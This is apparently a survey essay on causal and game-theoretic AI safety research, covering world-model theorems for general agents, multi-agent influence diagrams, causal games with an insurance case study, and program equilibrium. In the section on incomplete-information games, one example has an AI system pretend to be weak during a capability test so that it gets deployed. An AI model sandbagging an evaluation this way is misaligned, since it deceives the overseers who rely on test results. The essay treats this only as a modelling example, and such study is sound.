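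The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches its choice. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with unknown probability. For different values of k, the observer lets the agent choose between two goals, that the door opens at most k times in 100 presses or more than k times. If the agent switches when k is about 70, the probability is about 0.7.

An agent that cares only about the next step needs no such model. It needs to know only which action is most likely to work, and Richens and colleagues prove that its choices put no useful bounds on the probabilities.

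In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The models extracted from them were still accurate on average, and the models' errors shrank at about the rate the theorem predicts as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

The 2025 result recovers less causal knowledge than the 2024 one. If two features of the environment change together at each step, the transition probabilities generally do not show whether one causes the other. An agent can pursue any goal in that environment without knowing this, but it needs to know it to adapt when someone intervenes on one of the features. Adapting to new environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

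### Results from 2026

Later work mostly weakens the assumptions of the 2025 theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose at random and to environments they cannot fully observe. Agents that choose at random must still learn about the world, but the model extracted from them is less accurate, and the proof requires δ to be below one half.

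Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires the agent to do well on average rather than on every goal. Nayebi points out that when an agent cannot see the full state, good performance does not in general reveal the hidden mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same observations. Good performance shows only that the agent's memory distinguishes histories that require different predictions. Cifuentes reaches a stronger conclusion because, as Nayebi notes, the goals in that proof are fully observed. Nayebi also shows that even perfect knowledge of what each action does is not enough to answer counterfactual questions.

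Two papers from June 2026 make the agent more realistic. General agents are better at some tasks than others, so *World Models in Pieces* certifies their knowledge one transition at a time. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* removes the input that identifies the agent's task or environment, so any knowledge of the world has to be in the agent's memory. This addresses the Alignment Forum post's complaint about an agent that learns of changes from a source outside the world.

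None of these papers contradicts the 2024 theorem. Nayebi's examples concern agents with limited observation, whereas Richens and Everitt allow hidden variables but require agents to be robust to interventions on them.

### Reception among causal inference researchers

The work came out of Carey and Everitt's working group on incentives. In their conference slides, Richens and Everitt describe the group's subject as the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence. They argue in the paper that formal definitions of harm, deception and manipulation need a causal model of the environment, which is hard to build by hand, and that a capable agent could supply one.

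The International Conference on Learning Representations, a general machine-learning conference, selected the 2024 paper for an oral presentation. The 2025 paper also appeared at a general conference, whose proceedings list it as Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), *General agents need world models*. A retitled version adds a fourth author, Alexis Bellot, a causal inference researcher who had written about transportability with Bareinboim.

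Ceriscioli and Mohan provide the best evidence of outside uptake. They study causality at Oregon State University, have no apparent connection to the working group, and present their work as a contribution to adaptation and causal discovery, not to safety. They use Richens and Everitt's algorithm for finding the switch as a step in their own, and they generalise the theorem. Their later paper, *Planning Under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, represents shifts as interventions and lets a planner form beliefs about which shift has occurred. Causality researchers had not used and extended the safety researchers' theorems about incentives in this way.

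Nayebi, at Carnegie Mellon University, also extends the results from outside the group, though the work is more machine learning than causal inference. Nayebi takes the idea of a "selection theorem" from the safety researcher John Wentworth, so the paper is less independent of AI safety than Ceriscioli and Mohan's work. Other papers that use the results are clearly safety research. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adopts Richens and Everitt's definition of an agent to study how developers could find out what an AI system knows.

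The evidence is weaker in causal representation learning, which tries to find causal variables in raw data such as images. Richens and Everitt argue that their theorem justifies this research by showing that strong robustness requires a causal representation. *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI* (2024) cites the theorem, which is acceptance only at the second level. The theorem supports these researchers' goal more than it helps them reach it, since the proof takes the variables as given and finding them is much of the problem.

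Like the other safety results, the theorem appears to be missing from the 2026 survey of causal reinforcement learning.

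## Subgames and equilibrium refinements in multi-agent influence diagrams

Game theorists usually draw a game that unfolds over time as a tree, known as its extensive form. Each branching point is a chance event or a player's decision, and each path ends in a payoff for every player. When a player cannot tell several branching points apart, those points form an information set, and the player must act the same way at all of them. Because the tree has a separate path for every possible history, it grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

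In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, Koller and Milch (2001) avoided this growth by drawing one node per variable. In their main example, a new road runs from north to south, and the landowners along it choose what to build as it reaches them. Each owner has private information about their own land and sees only the two plots immediately to the north. With n owners, the MAID has n chance nodes and n decisions, and no decision has more than three parents, so the diagram grows in proportion to n. If every variable has three values, the tree has 3^(2n) endpoints, which is 6,561 for four owners and about 3 × 10³² for 34. But a simple MAID can be exponentially larger than the tree if earlier choices determine which decisions arise at all.

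### Which decisions depend on which

Solving a game piece by piece requires knowing which decisions depend on which. A decision D strategically relies on another decision D′ if changing the decision rule at D′ can make an optimal rule at D suboptimal. Koller and Milch test for this by adding a parent to D′ that represents its decision rule, as in the test for solubility. D may rely on D′ if this added parent is d-connected, given D and its parents, to a utility node that is downstream of D and belongs to D's owner. They proved that this test, s-reachability, is sound and complete.

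In one of their examples, Alice wants a clear view of the ocean and considers poisoning a tree in Bob's garden. Bob can see whether the tree is sick but not why, and he can pay for a tree doctor. Alice needs to know Bob's rule for hiring the doctor, because it affects her chance of killing the tree. Bob can decide without knowing Alice's rule, because he only needs to see the tree's condition. One can therefore solve Bob's decision before Alice's, even though he doesn't see everything she does.

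A player who sees another player's move may still need to know the rule behind it. In a simple card game, one player looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees only the bet. What the bet reveals about the card depends on the first player's rule for betting, so the second player's decision relies on that rule.

Koller and Milch's algorithm groups decisions that depend on one another cyclically. It first solves the groups that depend on no others, then works back through the rest. In the road example, each group is a pair of facing plots, and the algorithm solved the game with 34 owners in an hour and 21 minutes. In a follow-up, *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, Milch and Koller looked for observations that a player can safely ignore. Ignoring them can shrink the set of possible strategies exponentially.

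The algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium, but that equilibrium may not be plausible. Koller and Milch listed equilibrium refinements among the open questions. The full version of their paper, Koller and Milch (2003), appeared in *Games and Economic Behavior*, a game theory journal.

### Subgames in a diagram

In *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) supplied two of the missing refinements, partly to extend the theory of incentives from one agent to several.

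The first refinement depends on subgames, which are parts of a game that can be solved on their own. In a tree, a subgame is a branching point together with everything after it, provided that this does not split an information set. In a MAID, it is based on a set of variables that meets two conditions:

1. If the set contains a decision, it also contains every variable whose probabilities or decision rule could affect the best choice there. An extension of s-reachability to chance and utility nodes identifies these variables.
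2. If the set contains two variables, it also contains everything on any directed path between them.

Each way of fixing the values of the variables outside the set gives one subgame. The whole game is a subgame of itself, and smaller subgames are called proper. A policy profile is a subgame perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. Reinhard Selten introduced this idea for game trees in 1965.

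Hammond and colleagues give the example of two autonomous taxis that each choose one of two hotels to stop outside. The second taxi sees where the first has stopped before it chooses. Guests of the expensive hotel tip better, but taxis at the same hotel compete for guests.

| First taxi stops at | Second taxi stops at | First taxi's payoff | Second taxi's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive hotel | Expensive hotel | 2 | 2 |
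| Expensive hotel | Cheap hotel | 5 | 3 |
| Cheap hotel | Expensive hotel | 3 | 5 |
| Cheap hotel | Cheap hotel | 1 | 1 |

There are three Nash equilibria in which neither taxi randomises:

1. The second taxi always goes to whichever hotel is free, and the first takes the expensive one.
2. The second taxi always goes to the expensive hotel, and the first takes the cheap one.
3. The second taxi always goes to the cheap hotel, and the first takes the expensive one.

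Allowing the taxis to randomise adds equilibria but no new outcomes, because the second taxi would randomise only after a move the first never makes.

The second taxi sees the first taxi's choice and doesn't need to know the rule behind it. The second taxi's decision and utility therefore form a proper subgame, with one version for each hotel the first might have chosen. The second equilibrium is not subgame perfect because it depends on the second taxi's threat to follow the first to the expensive hotel, where it would earn 2 instead of the 3 it could earn at the cheap one. The third fails because the second taxi would earn 1 by joining the first at the cheap hotel and 5 by going to the expensive one. Only the first equilibrium is subgame perfect.

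### Why a MAID can have more subgames than its tree

The taxi game's tree has the same subgames as its MAID. A game's tree and MAID can have different subgames when a player lacks information that turns out not to matter. Hammond and colleagues' 2023 paper on causality in games illustrates this with a variant of the hiring game from the first section, in which the firm cares whether a worker has a degree but not whether they are hard-working.

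Suppose the firm gains 3 from hiring a graduate and loses 2 from hiring anyone else, while the worker's payoffs are as before. In one Nash equilibrium, the firm hires nobody and nobody studies. A worker who won't be hired gains nothing by studying, and the firm never has to turn a graduate away. But if a graduate did apply, the firm would give up 3 by rejecting them, so its policy is an empty threat.

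Subgame perfection in the tree does not rule this out. The firm cannot see a worker's temperament, so its information set for graduates contains two nodes, one for hard-working graduates and one for lazy ones. These nodes are on separate branches, so any smaller subtree containing one would leave out the other and split the information set. The tree therefore has no proper subgames, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect.

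In the MAID, no arrow runs from temperament to the firm's utility. Once the firm has seen whether the worker has a degree, neither the worker's temperament nor their policy can affect its best choice. The firm's decision and utility therefore form a subgame in which it has to hire graduates. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the firm hires graduates and nobody else, and everybody studies.

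In the original game, the firm does care about temperament. The degree is then a collider between the worker's rule and their temperament, so observing it opens a path from the rule to the firm's utility. As in the card game, the firm has to know the worker's rule to interpret the degree, and the MAID has no proper subgames.

### Trembling hands

Selten's later refinement, trembling-hand perfection, does not need subgames. It uses modified versions of the game in which each player must choose every action with at least some small probability, as if by mistake. An equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of these modified games as the probability of mistakes goes to zero. Hammond and colleagues define this refinement for MAIDs too.

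In their example, two governments decide at the same time whether to launch a cyber-attack on each other. A government loses 2 if both attack, 4 if only the other attacks, and nothing otherwise. Neither attacking is a Nash equilibrium, and it is subgame perfect because simultaneous moves leave no proper subgame. But if the other side attacks by mistake with a small probability ε, a government expects to lose 2ε if it attacks and 4ε if it does not, so the only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is for both to attack.

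Trembling-hand perfection also removes the empty threat from the hiring game. If a few workers study by mistake, the firm meets some graduates, and its best response is to hire them. A game theorist could reach this conclusion from the game tree alone. The extra subgames make subgame perfection a stronger requirement, but in this example an existing refinement already rules out everything they rule out.

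### Translating between MAIDs and trees

Hammond and colleagues turn a MAID into a game tree by ordering the variables so that parents come before their children, then branching on each variable in turn. Two branching points for the same decision belong to one information set if the decision's parents have the same values at both.

The reverse translation, from tree to diagram, needs information that the tree omits. The taxi game's tree has two branching points for the second taxi, one for each hotel the first might have chosen, and the analyst must specify that both represent the same real-world decision. The procedure merges such points into one variable and draws arrows to it from all earlier variables, then removes arrows into decisions from anything the player does not observe. Merging can create combinations of observations that no path in the tree produces. The equivalence does not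 cover players' choices in those cases because they cannot affect the result.

Under either translation, each strategy profile in the tree corresponds to a policy profile in the MAID that gives every player the same expected utility. Nash and trembling-hand perfect equilibria therefore carry over in both directions. Every subgame in the tree has a counterpart in the MAID, so a subgame perfect equilibrium of the MAID is also subgame perfect in the tree. The converse fails when the MAID has extra subgames, as in the hiring game.

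The extra subgames also save computation. Hammond and colleagues' algorithm solves the innermost subgames first, then treats the solved decisions as chance nodes, so it never builds a tree for the whole game. Most of the time saved comes from Koller and Milch's method of solving groups of decisions in order. The algorithm's new feature is that it finds all the subgame perfect equilibria in which nobody randomises.

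### Players who forget

In 2023 Hammond and colleagues proved that a MAID has a subgame perfect equilibrium whenever every player has sufficient recall. A player has sufficient recall when the solubility condition holds for that player's own decisions. If any player lacks it, there may be no subgame perfect equilibrium.

AI systems can have memory problems that people do not. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) gives the example of an agent first run in a simulation to check that another copy will be trustworthy in the real world.

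Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, distinguish forgetful players from absent-minded ones. A forgetful player loses track of something they observed or chose earlier. In one example, Alice and Bob play matching pennies, where each picks heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. Bob must submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day, by which time he has forgotten it. He loses if the two choices disagree. If he always plays heads, Alice can exploit this, but if he randomises separately each time, he sometimes contradicts himself and loses. The game has no Nash equilibrium in which players randomise separately at each decision. It does have one if Bob can toss a coin beforehand to choose a plan for both occasions, and every MAID has an equilibrium of this type.

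An absent-minded player does not know whether they have already made a decision. The standard example is a driver who passes two exits that look alike and earns 0 for taking the first, 4 for taking the second and 1 for taking neither. A driver who always exits earns 0, and one who never exits earns 1. Exiting with probability 1/3 each time earns

2/3 × 1/3 × 4 + (2/3)² × 1 = 4/3.

An absent-minded player can therefore do better by randomising at each decision than by following any fixed plan. Fox and colleagues show the two types of memory loss in the diagram by adding nodes for the decision rules. The forgetful Bob has a separate rule for each decision, while the driver has one rule with arrows to both decisions.

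They also let a mediator coordinate the players. In another hiring example, Alice is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and can send Bob one of two signals, neither of which affects her payoff. A lazy Alice can send the same signal as a hard-working one, so Bob can't learn which she is and never hires her. Their average payoffs are 0 for Alice and 6 for Bob. Now suppose a mediator secretly picks one signal, advises Bob to hire only if he receives it, and tells Alice which it is only if she is hard-working. A lazy Alice guesses right half the time, so if Bob receives the right signal, Alice is twice as likely to be hard-working as lazy, and he does better by hiring her. The average payoffs rise to 3.5 for Alice and 6.5 for Bob.

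### Players who disagree about the game

An ordinary MAID assumes all the players know which game they are playing. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) drop this assumption in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*. In their example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its abilities truthfully. The human already knows how capable the system is and will deploy it only if it is honest. The system thinks the human is testing for dangerous capabilities and will deploy it only if it seems weak. A highly capable system therefore pretends to be weak, and the human does not deploy it. These strategies are not a Nash equilibrium of the real game or of the game the system thinks it is playing.

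Foxabbott and colleagues' model is a collection of MAIDs, each with every player's beliefs about which MAID in the collection is the real game. Most work on games with incomplete information assumes that players' beliefs come from a common prior, which this example rules out. Foxabbott and colleagues use the translations by Hammond and colleagues to prove that their model is equivalent to a version of game trees with inconsistent beliefs. They also prove that a Nash equilibrium exists if the collection is finite and the players have perfect recall.

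They consider this equilibrium unrealistic because it allows a player to expect irrational behaviour from others for no reason. They propose instead to start from a player who treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed, find that player's best response, and work upwards through the layers of beliefs about beliefs.

### PyCID and uptake by game theorists

Hammond and colleagues released their algorithm in the PyCID library, and van Merwijk and colleagues later added their value-of-information test to it. PyCID draws MAIDs, finds which decisions rely on which, and converts the diagrams into game trees. It calls Gambit, a program that game theorists already use, to solve groups of decisions that rely on each other. PyCID's known users are its developers and their collaborators. In 2023, for example, Hammond and colleagues used it to show that subgames make MAIDs much faster to solve than trees.

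MAIDs have had some uptake outside AI safety. The MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, links Koller and Milch's 2003 article to work on airport security, statistical tests that an adversary may interfere with, and games in which one player's action encourages others to act. But Koller and Milch were not working on AI safety, and this interest is in their original diagrams.

No game theorists outside the Oxford and DeepMind group appear to have used the refinements. The refinements first appeared in 2021 at a conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, which covers game theory among other subjects. The paper on imperfect recall appeared at a venue closer to game theory, a 2023 conference on rationality and knowledge that game theorists attend. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), a later study of forgetful players, still defines its games as trees rather than influence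 diagrams.

Foxabbott and colleagues built on the translations but not the refinements. They are close to the original group, since Foxabbott is at Oxford and Fox and colleagues thank Ward for feedback. In 2025, Foxabbott and colleagues described causal games, the version of MAIDs that supports questions about interventions, as extensively applied to "problems in safe AI" and mentioned no applications in economics.

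Game theorists have little reason to switch from game trees to MAIDs. The equivalence results show that MAIDs preserve concepts game theorists already have, and they can keep using trees unless a game is too large to solve that way. For such games, Koller and Milch's algorithm has been available since 2001.

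## Causal questions in games and who has used the framework

Suppose a government sends every worker in the hiring game to university. If the firm knows this, it will realise that a degree no longer distinguishes workers from each other; otherwise it will keep using its old hiring rule. Ordinary causal models cannot express this difference, because an intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. In a game, some of those other mechanisms are the players' strategies, which may change when the players learn of the intervention.

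In 2023 Hammond and colleagues introduced causal games to deal with this problem. A causal game is a MAID whose arrows are causal, so it becomes an ordinary causal model once every player has a policy. A structural causal game also has noise terms, which are needed to answer counterfactual questions. The framework is mainly for analysing AI systems, but Hammond and colleagues also suggest uses in economics.

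### Adding strategies to the diagram

Koller and Milch tested whether one decision relied on another by giving the second an extra parent representing its decision rule. Hammond and colleagues give every variable an extra parent, called a mechanism variable. For a decision, this is the decision rule, and for a chance or utility variable, it is the set of numbers that determine the variable's probabilities given its direct causes. The statistician Philip Dawid had already drawn diagrams with mechanism variables but had not studied how they depend on one another. Hammond and colleagues add arrows into each decision rule from whatever the player takes into account when choosing it, producing a mechanised game.

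In the hiring game, the worker's best rule depends on the firm's rule and the firm's best rule depends on the worker's, so the new arrows form a cycle. There may also be several equally good rules. Hammond and colleagues therefore describe each player's choice with a rationality relation, which gives the set of rules the player might choose for each setting of the other mechanisms. For a player who always plays a best response at decision D, it is

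r_D(m) = argmax_π E[U | π, m],

where m stands for all the other mechanisms, π is a decision rule for D and U is the player's total utility.

A policy profile that satisfies all the players' relations is a rational outcome. If every player has one decision and plays a best response, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria. Other relations can represent subgame perfection, or a player who settles for any payoff within some small amount of the best.

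### Which mechanisms matter to a player

A mechanism is relevant to a decision rule if changing that mechanism alone can change the set of rules the player might choose. For players who play best responses, Hammond and colleagues prove a sound and complete graphical criterion. It uses the diagram with mechanism variables but no arrows between them. The mechanism of a variable V is relevant to the rule for D if and only if it is d-connected to at least one of the following:

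1. the player's utilities downstream of D, given D and its parents;
2. the parents of D.

The first condition extends s-reachability, Koller and Milch's test, from decision rules to all mechanisms. The second is needed because a best response can include foolish instructions for situations that never arise. Workers know their own temperament, so the proportion of lazy workers should not affect what any of them does, given the firm's hiring rule. But if no workers were lazy, a rule under which lazy workers acted foolishly would not lower the expected payoff, so it would still count as a best response. The proportion is therefore relevant to the worker's rule, although this does not follow from s-reachability alone.

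In the proof, two probability distributions determine a player's best response. The first is the distribution of the player's downstream utilities given the decision and what the player observes, and the second is the distribution of those observations. An older theorem about Bayesian networks, by Geiger, Verma and Pearl, shows when changing one variable's parameters can change a given probability. The same method works for other rationality relations if one can identify the probabilities that determine the choice.

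In the hiring game, the criterion removes two arrows, because neither the firm nor the worker needs to know the other's payoffs if they know the other's rule.

### Secret and announced interventions

Hammond and colleagues call an intervention pre-policy if the players know about it when they choose their policies and post-policy if they do not. The distinction does not depend on the order of play. A post-policy intervention changes a variable and leaves all the strategies unchanged, while a pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable, and its effects spread along the new arrows to other players' rules.

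A game can have several equilibria, and an analyst may have no reason to expect one over the others. Hammond and colleagues therefore answer each causal question separately for every rational outcome and return all the answers. The analyst can then check whether something is true in all equilibria, report the highest and lowest values, or assign a probability to each equilibrium.

If half of all workers are hard-working, the hiring game has three groups of equilibria:

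1. Nobody studies. The firm hires everyone without a degree, and would hire a graduate with some probability q, which can be anything from 0 to 1.
2. Half of the hard-working workers study, and none of the lazy ones do. The firm hires every graduate and 80% of the others.
3. Everybody studies. The firm hires every graduate, and would hire someone without a degree with a probability of at most 60%.

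Now suppose the government secretly sends everyone to university, which costs the average worker 1.5. The firm keeps its old rule. In the second and third groups it hires all graduates, so the average worker's payoff is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. In the first group the payoff is 5q − 1.5, which can be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. (Hammond and colleagues list only the two extremes.)

If the government announces the policy first, the firm knows that half of all graduates are hard-working. It gains 0.5 on average by hiring a graduate and loses 0.5 by rejecting one, so it hires every graduate. The only possible answer is then 3.5, because the announcement rules out the cases in which the firm rejects some or all graduates.

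Merely observing that a worker went to university gives a third answer. It rules out the first group of equilibria, where nobody studies. In the second group, the worker must be hard-working and gets 4. In the third, the worker gets 3.5 on average.

The government might instead announce a lottery that sends half of all workers to university. A degree would then be unrelated to temperament, so the firm would hire everyone and the average payoff would be 4.25. Workers do not study at random in any equilibrium of the original game, so the lottery cannot be observed there and must be modelled as an intervention.

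Players' reactions also make it harder to extend the single-agent incentive tests to games. Extra information never harms a lone decision-maker, but it can harm a player if the others know about it and adjust their strategies.

Analysts can ask some of these questions with a game tree. But a tree puts all events in a fixed order, so an intervention cannot make a variable depend on later events. Answers to counterfactual questions can also change with the order, unless the analyst moves all the randomness to the start of the tree. Causal questions are therefore a better reason to use a diagram than finding equilibria is.

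### What would have happened otherwise

Games complicate the standard procedure for answering counterfactual questions in two ways.

One is that players may randomise. Suppose the firm rejects a worker without a degree, as it does 20% of the time in the second group of equilibria. If it also randomised for graduates, would it have rejected the same worker with a degree? We can't tell from its hiring probabilities, because the same random draw may or may not have decided both cases. Hammond and colleagues assume an independent draw for each situation and each decision rule.

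The other complication is that players choose again after a pre-policy intervention, so the analyst has to decide how much to infer about the new equilibrium from the one actually played. Recomputing all the strategies is simplest, but it can discard evidence about strategies that the intervention could not have affected. The alternative is to keep those strategies and recompute the rest. Hammond and colleagues use the simpler approach and provide an algorithm for the other.

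Hammond and colleagues ask, for example, what payoff a worker who did not study would have got if someone had secretly sent them to university. In the second group of equilibria, two-thirds of the workers who do not study are lazy, so the average cost of studying would have been 1.67 and the average payoff 3.33. In the first group, the payoff could have been anything from −1.5 to 3.5, as before. They give 3.5 as the only answer, which does not follow from the equilibria they list, but this does not affect their definitions.

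### Insurance prices

The most detailed application is to a proposal by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to stop insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones. Hammond and colleagues model two home insurers that set prices at the same time and a customer who then stays, switches or buys nothing. They use figures from the UK market from 2013 to 2018. A policy costs £206 to supply and is worth £296 to the customer. Switching costs £38 in time and effort for the 72% of customers who are "savvy", and the other 28% never switch. Hammond and colleagues assume that the first firm starts with 60% of customers.

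The firms would know about the ban before setting their prices, so the ban is a pre-policy intervention. It removes the arrows from the customer's current insurer to the two prices. Before the ban, each firm charges new customers £206 and existing ones £244. Afterwards, according to Hammond and colleagues, the first firm charges everyone £288 and the second charges everyone £250.

| What the FCA expected | Reported result |
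|---|---|
| Fewer customers switch | Confirmed: 36% before and 21.6% after, averaged over equilibria |
| Customers who switch pay more | Confirmed: £206 before, £250 after |
| Customers who renew pay less | Contradicted: £244 before, £250 or £288 after |
| Customers are better off on average | Contradicted: their average gain falls from £52 to about £23 |

If the regulator also eliminated the cost of switching for savvy customers, both firms would charge £224 and the average gain would rise to £72.

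However, the prices of £288 and £250 do not appear to be an equilibrium of the model. At those prices, the first firm's savvy customers are indifferent between staying and switching. If they stay, the second firm could raise its price to £295 without losing any customers. If they switch, the first firm could keep them by charging £1 less. If only some switch, at least one firm would still gain by changing its price. The £224 prices have a similar problem, since at least one firm would gain by undercutting the other by £1. The case study shows well how to state a regulator's question precisely, but its figures are not evidence about the ban. Hammond and colleagues call the model highly simplified.

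### Settable systems and an earlier kind of causal game

Econometricians already had a framework for causal questions about people who optimise, called settable systems, developed by Halbert White and Karim Chalak. Each variable that can be changed has two versions. The "response" is the output of the variable's own function, and the "setting" is the input to other variables' functions. This allows variables to depend on one another in a cycle.

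Hammond and colleagues consider settable systems perhaps the closest work to their own. The two approaches differ mainly in how they treat multiple equilibria. In a settable system, the analyst specifies the procedure by which players choose actions and, if there are several equilibria, the procedure that selects one. In the hiring game, the analyst would have to specify how the firm treats graduates when it never meets any, and the range from −1.5 to 3.5 would shrink to a single number. Hammond and colleagues accept that settable systems may be better for studying the details of a learning or optimisation algorithm. Causal games are more useful when nobody knows how the players reached their equilibrium.

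Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante had already used the term "causal game" in 2019 for games in which an unknown causal model determines the outcomes of players' actions. Hammond and colleagues consider this model simpler and more restricted than their own, but it does not rely on their assumption that all players know the game's parameters.

Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, restate the earlier idea using MAIDs and rename it the "causal Bayesian game". Each player has beliefs about which of several diagrams is correct and about what the other players believe. In their example, an attacker does not know whether a defender can retaliate, but the defender thinks there is a 50% chance that the attacker does know. Foxabbott and colleagues' collections of MAIDs address similar uncertainty.

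### Interventions that only some players know about

In the 2023 framework, either everyone knows about an intervention before choosing a policy or nobody does. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) allows any subset of players to know about it. For example, a government might tell workers about a new university grant without telling firms.

They build every intervention from four basic operations: changing how a variable is determined, changing a mechanism variable, adding a variable, and removing one. They prove that these operations are sound (each is a valid intervention) and complete (every intervention is some combination of them). An intervention here is any change that replaces the probability distributions the game can produce with those of a modified game.

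Mishra and colleagues apply this to taxes and rewards, and to commitment, where a player gains by fixing a policy before the game begins. In the taxi game from the previous section, the benefit of commitment depends on whether the other taxi knows about it. Suppose the second taxi commits to always stopping at the expensive hotel. If the first taxi knows this, it goes to the cheap hotel, and the second earns 5 instead of the 3 it would earn in the subgame perfect equilibrium. If the first taxi doesn't know, it goes to the expensive hotel as before and both earn 2. A threat that subgame perfection rules out can therefore benefit a player who can publicly commit to it.

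Fox and Wooldridge also co-wrote the 2023 paper, so this is not a case of outside researchers adopting the framework. Mishra and colleagues list several uses of causal games and causal influence diagrams, nearly all of them about the safety or fairness of AI systems. The clearest exception is a 2007 paper by Pfeffer and Gal on players' reasoning patterns, but it predates causal games.

### Policy analysis, logic and economics

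Vonk and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that people outside AI safety have noticed the framework. They work at Leiden University, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies and Tecnológico de Monterrey, and wrote their paper as a guide for practitioners. They adopt Hammond and colleagues' definition of a causal game and apply it to military deterrence. A country whose forces are equally likely to be strong or weak sends an adversary an explicit or a vague warning. In one equilibrium, the country sends an explicit warning only when it is strong, and the adversary attacks only when the country is weak. The country's expected payoff is 1 when it chooses to send an explicit warning, but 0 if its allies force it to send one whether it is strong or weak.

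This is a post-policy intervention, so once the equilibrium is given, the calculation needs only an ordinary causal model. Vonk and colleagues leave out pre-policy interventions, which they say make no further difference to practical implementation, and counterfactuals, whose practical usefulness they doubt. The paper therefore uses the definition of a causal game but not the mechanised games or the relevance criterion, which are the framework's main technical contributions.

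Vonk and colleagues also say that practical applications of this kind of work "remain limited", and that researchers often avoid both causal and game-theoretic models because they are hard to understand and implement. One practical advantage of causal games is that analysts don't have to estimate the probabilities of the players' decisions, because they get these by solving the game. They still have to find or estimate the diagram, the payoffs and the probabilities of chance events.

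*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) instead converts a structural causal model into a concurrent game structure, a network of states in which the agents' simultaneous moves determine the next state. The structure has no payoffs, so the analysis covers what a group of agents could bring about rather than what it would be rational for them to do.

In their example, a distracted driver approaches an obstacle, and a detector alerts the car's driving assistant, which brakes. Switching off either the detector or the assistant would have led to a collision, so each is a cause of the car's safe stop. The main theorem is that if a group's actions caused an outcome in this sense, the group had a strategy that would have prevented it, provided everyone else acted as the causal model prescribes.

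That proviso makes the approach resemble a post-policy intervention, since the other agents do not adapt. Hammond and colleagues want to use pre-policy interventions to study responsibility. They suggest, for example, that a player may share the blame for another's harmful action if the first player's change of strategy left the second no other rational choice. Kerkhove and colleagues cite the 2023 paper in one paragraph, to contrast its game-theoretic approach with their own logic-based one, but do not use its framework. They discuss two other groups' methods for building games from causal models at least as closely, so causal games are one of several competing approaches in this field.

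*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) is the closest work to economics. It extends the single-agent version of a structural causal game with two features that economic models need. It adds limits on decisions, such as a consumer's budget, and inputs with no specified value or probability, which let an analyst join one model to another.

They use d-separation to determine when the later part of a joined model can be solved first, relying on Koller and Milch's theory of which decisions depend on which. For example, if each part has 1,000 possible policies and the variables connecting them can take 10 values, solving the parts in turn takes about 11,000 evaluations instead of a million. In a simple model of saving over two periods, only the money the consumer saves connects the periods. If high spending now also makes the consumer harder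 to satisfy later, current spending connects them too.

Repeating such a model over time produces a structural causal decision process. In another example, an agent pays to remember the past more accurately, as a firm pays for data storage. Standard models of decisions under partial observation usually treat the agent's memory as given, whereas here the agent chooses how accurately to remember.

Benthall and Lujan extend the framework and have no apparent connection to Hammond's group, although their work is not wholly separate from AI safety. They list AI safety among the fields they draw on, and one of their funders is the Future of Life Foundation, which is concerned with risks from advanced technology. They have not yet used the part of the framework that deals with games. Their paper covers a single agent, without mechanised games or pre-policy interventions, and leaves models with several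 agents for later.

Benthall and Lujan say that economics has been slow to adopt even Pearl's causal diagrams. Causal games therefore face two obstacles there, unfamiliar notation and an existing alternative in settable systems. The framework's own inventors did the insurance study, and neither Vonk and colleagues nor Benthall and Lujan apply a causal game to a real market. Economists may have used causal games elsewhere, but so far outside researchers have most clearly taken up the basic definitions and the single-agent model, not the theory about how players respond to interventions.

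## Equilibria between programs that can read each other

In the taxi game, the second taxi gained by committing to the expensive hotel, provided the first taxi knew about it. Players who act through computer programs can make such commitments depend on each other, because each program can read the other's code before it acts. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a program that receives the other programs' source code and outputs an action or a probability for each action. It defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of this game.

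The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so in the ordinary game the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

### Comparing source code

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

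The idea predates 2004. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces it to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, and notes that both Rubinstein (in a 1998 book) and Tennenholtz extended it to a "folk theorem" covering other games. In Tennenholtz's version, the shared program contains an agreed strategy for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. If one player's program differs from the rest, the others punish that player by holding them to the lowest payoff they can enforce. An equilibrium can therefore produce any payoffs that the players can reach with independent strategies and that give everyone at least this minimum.

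In the prisoner's dilemma the minimum is 1. In one possible equilibrium, the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates 60% of the time, giving them average payoffs of 1.8 and 3.8. The theorem therefore allows unequal outcomes as well as fair ones.

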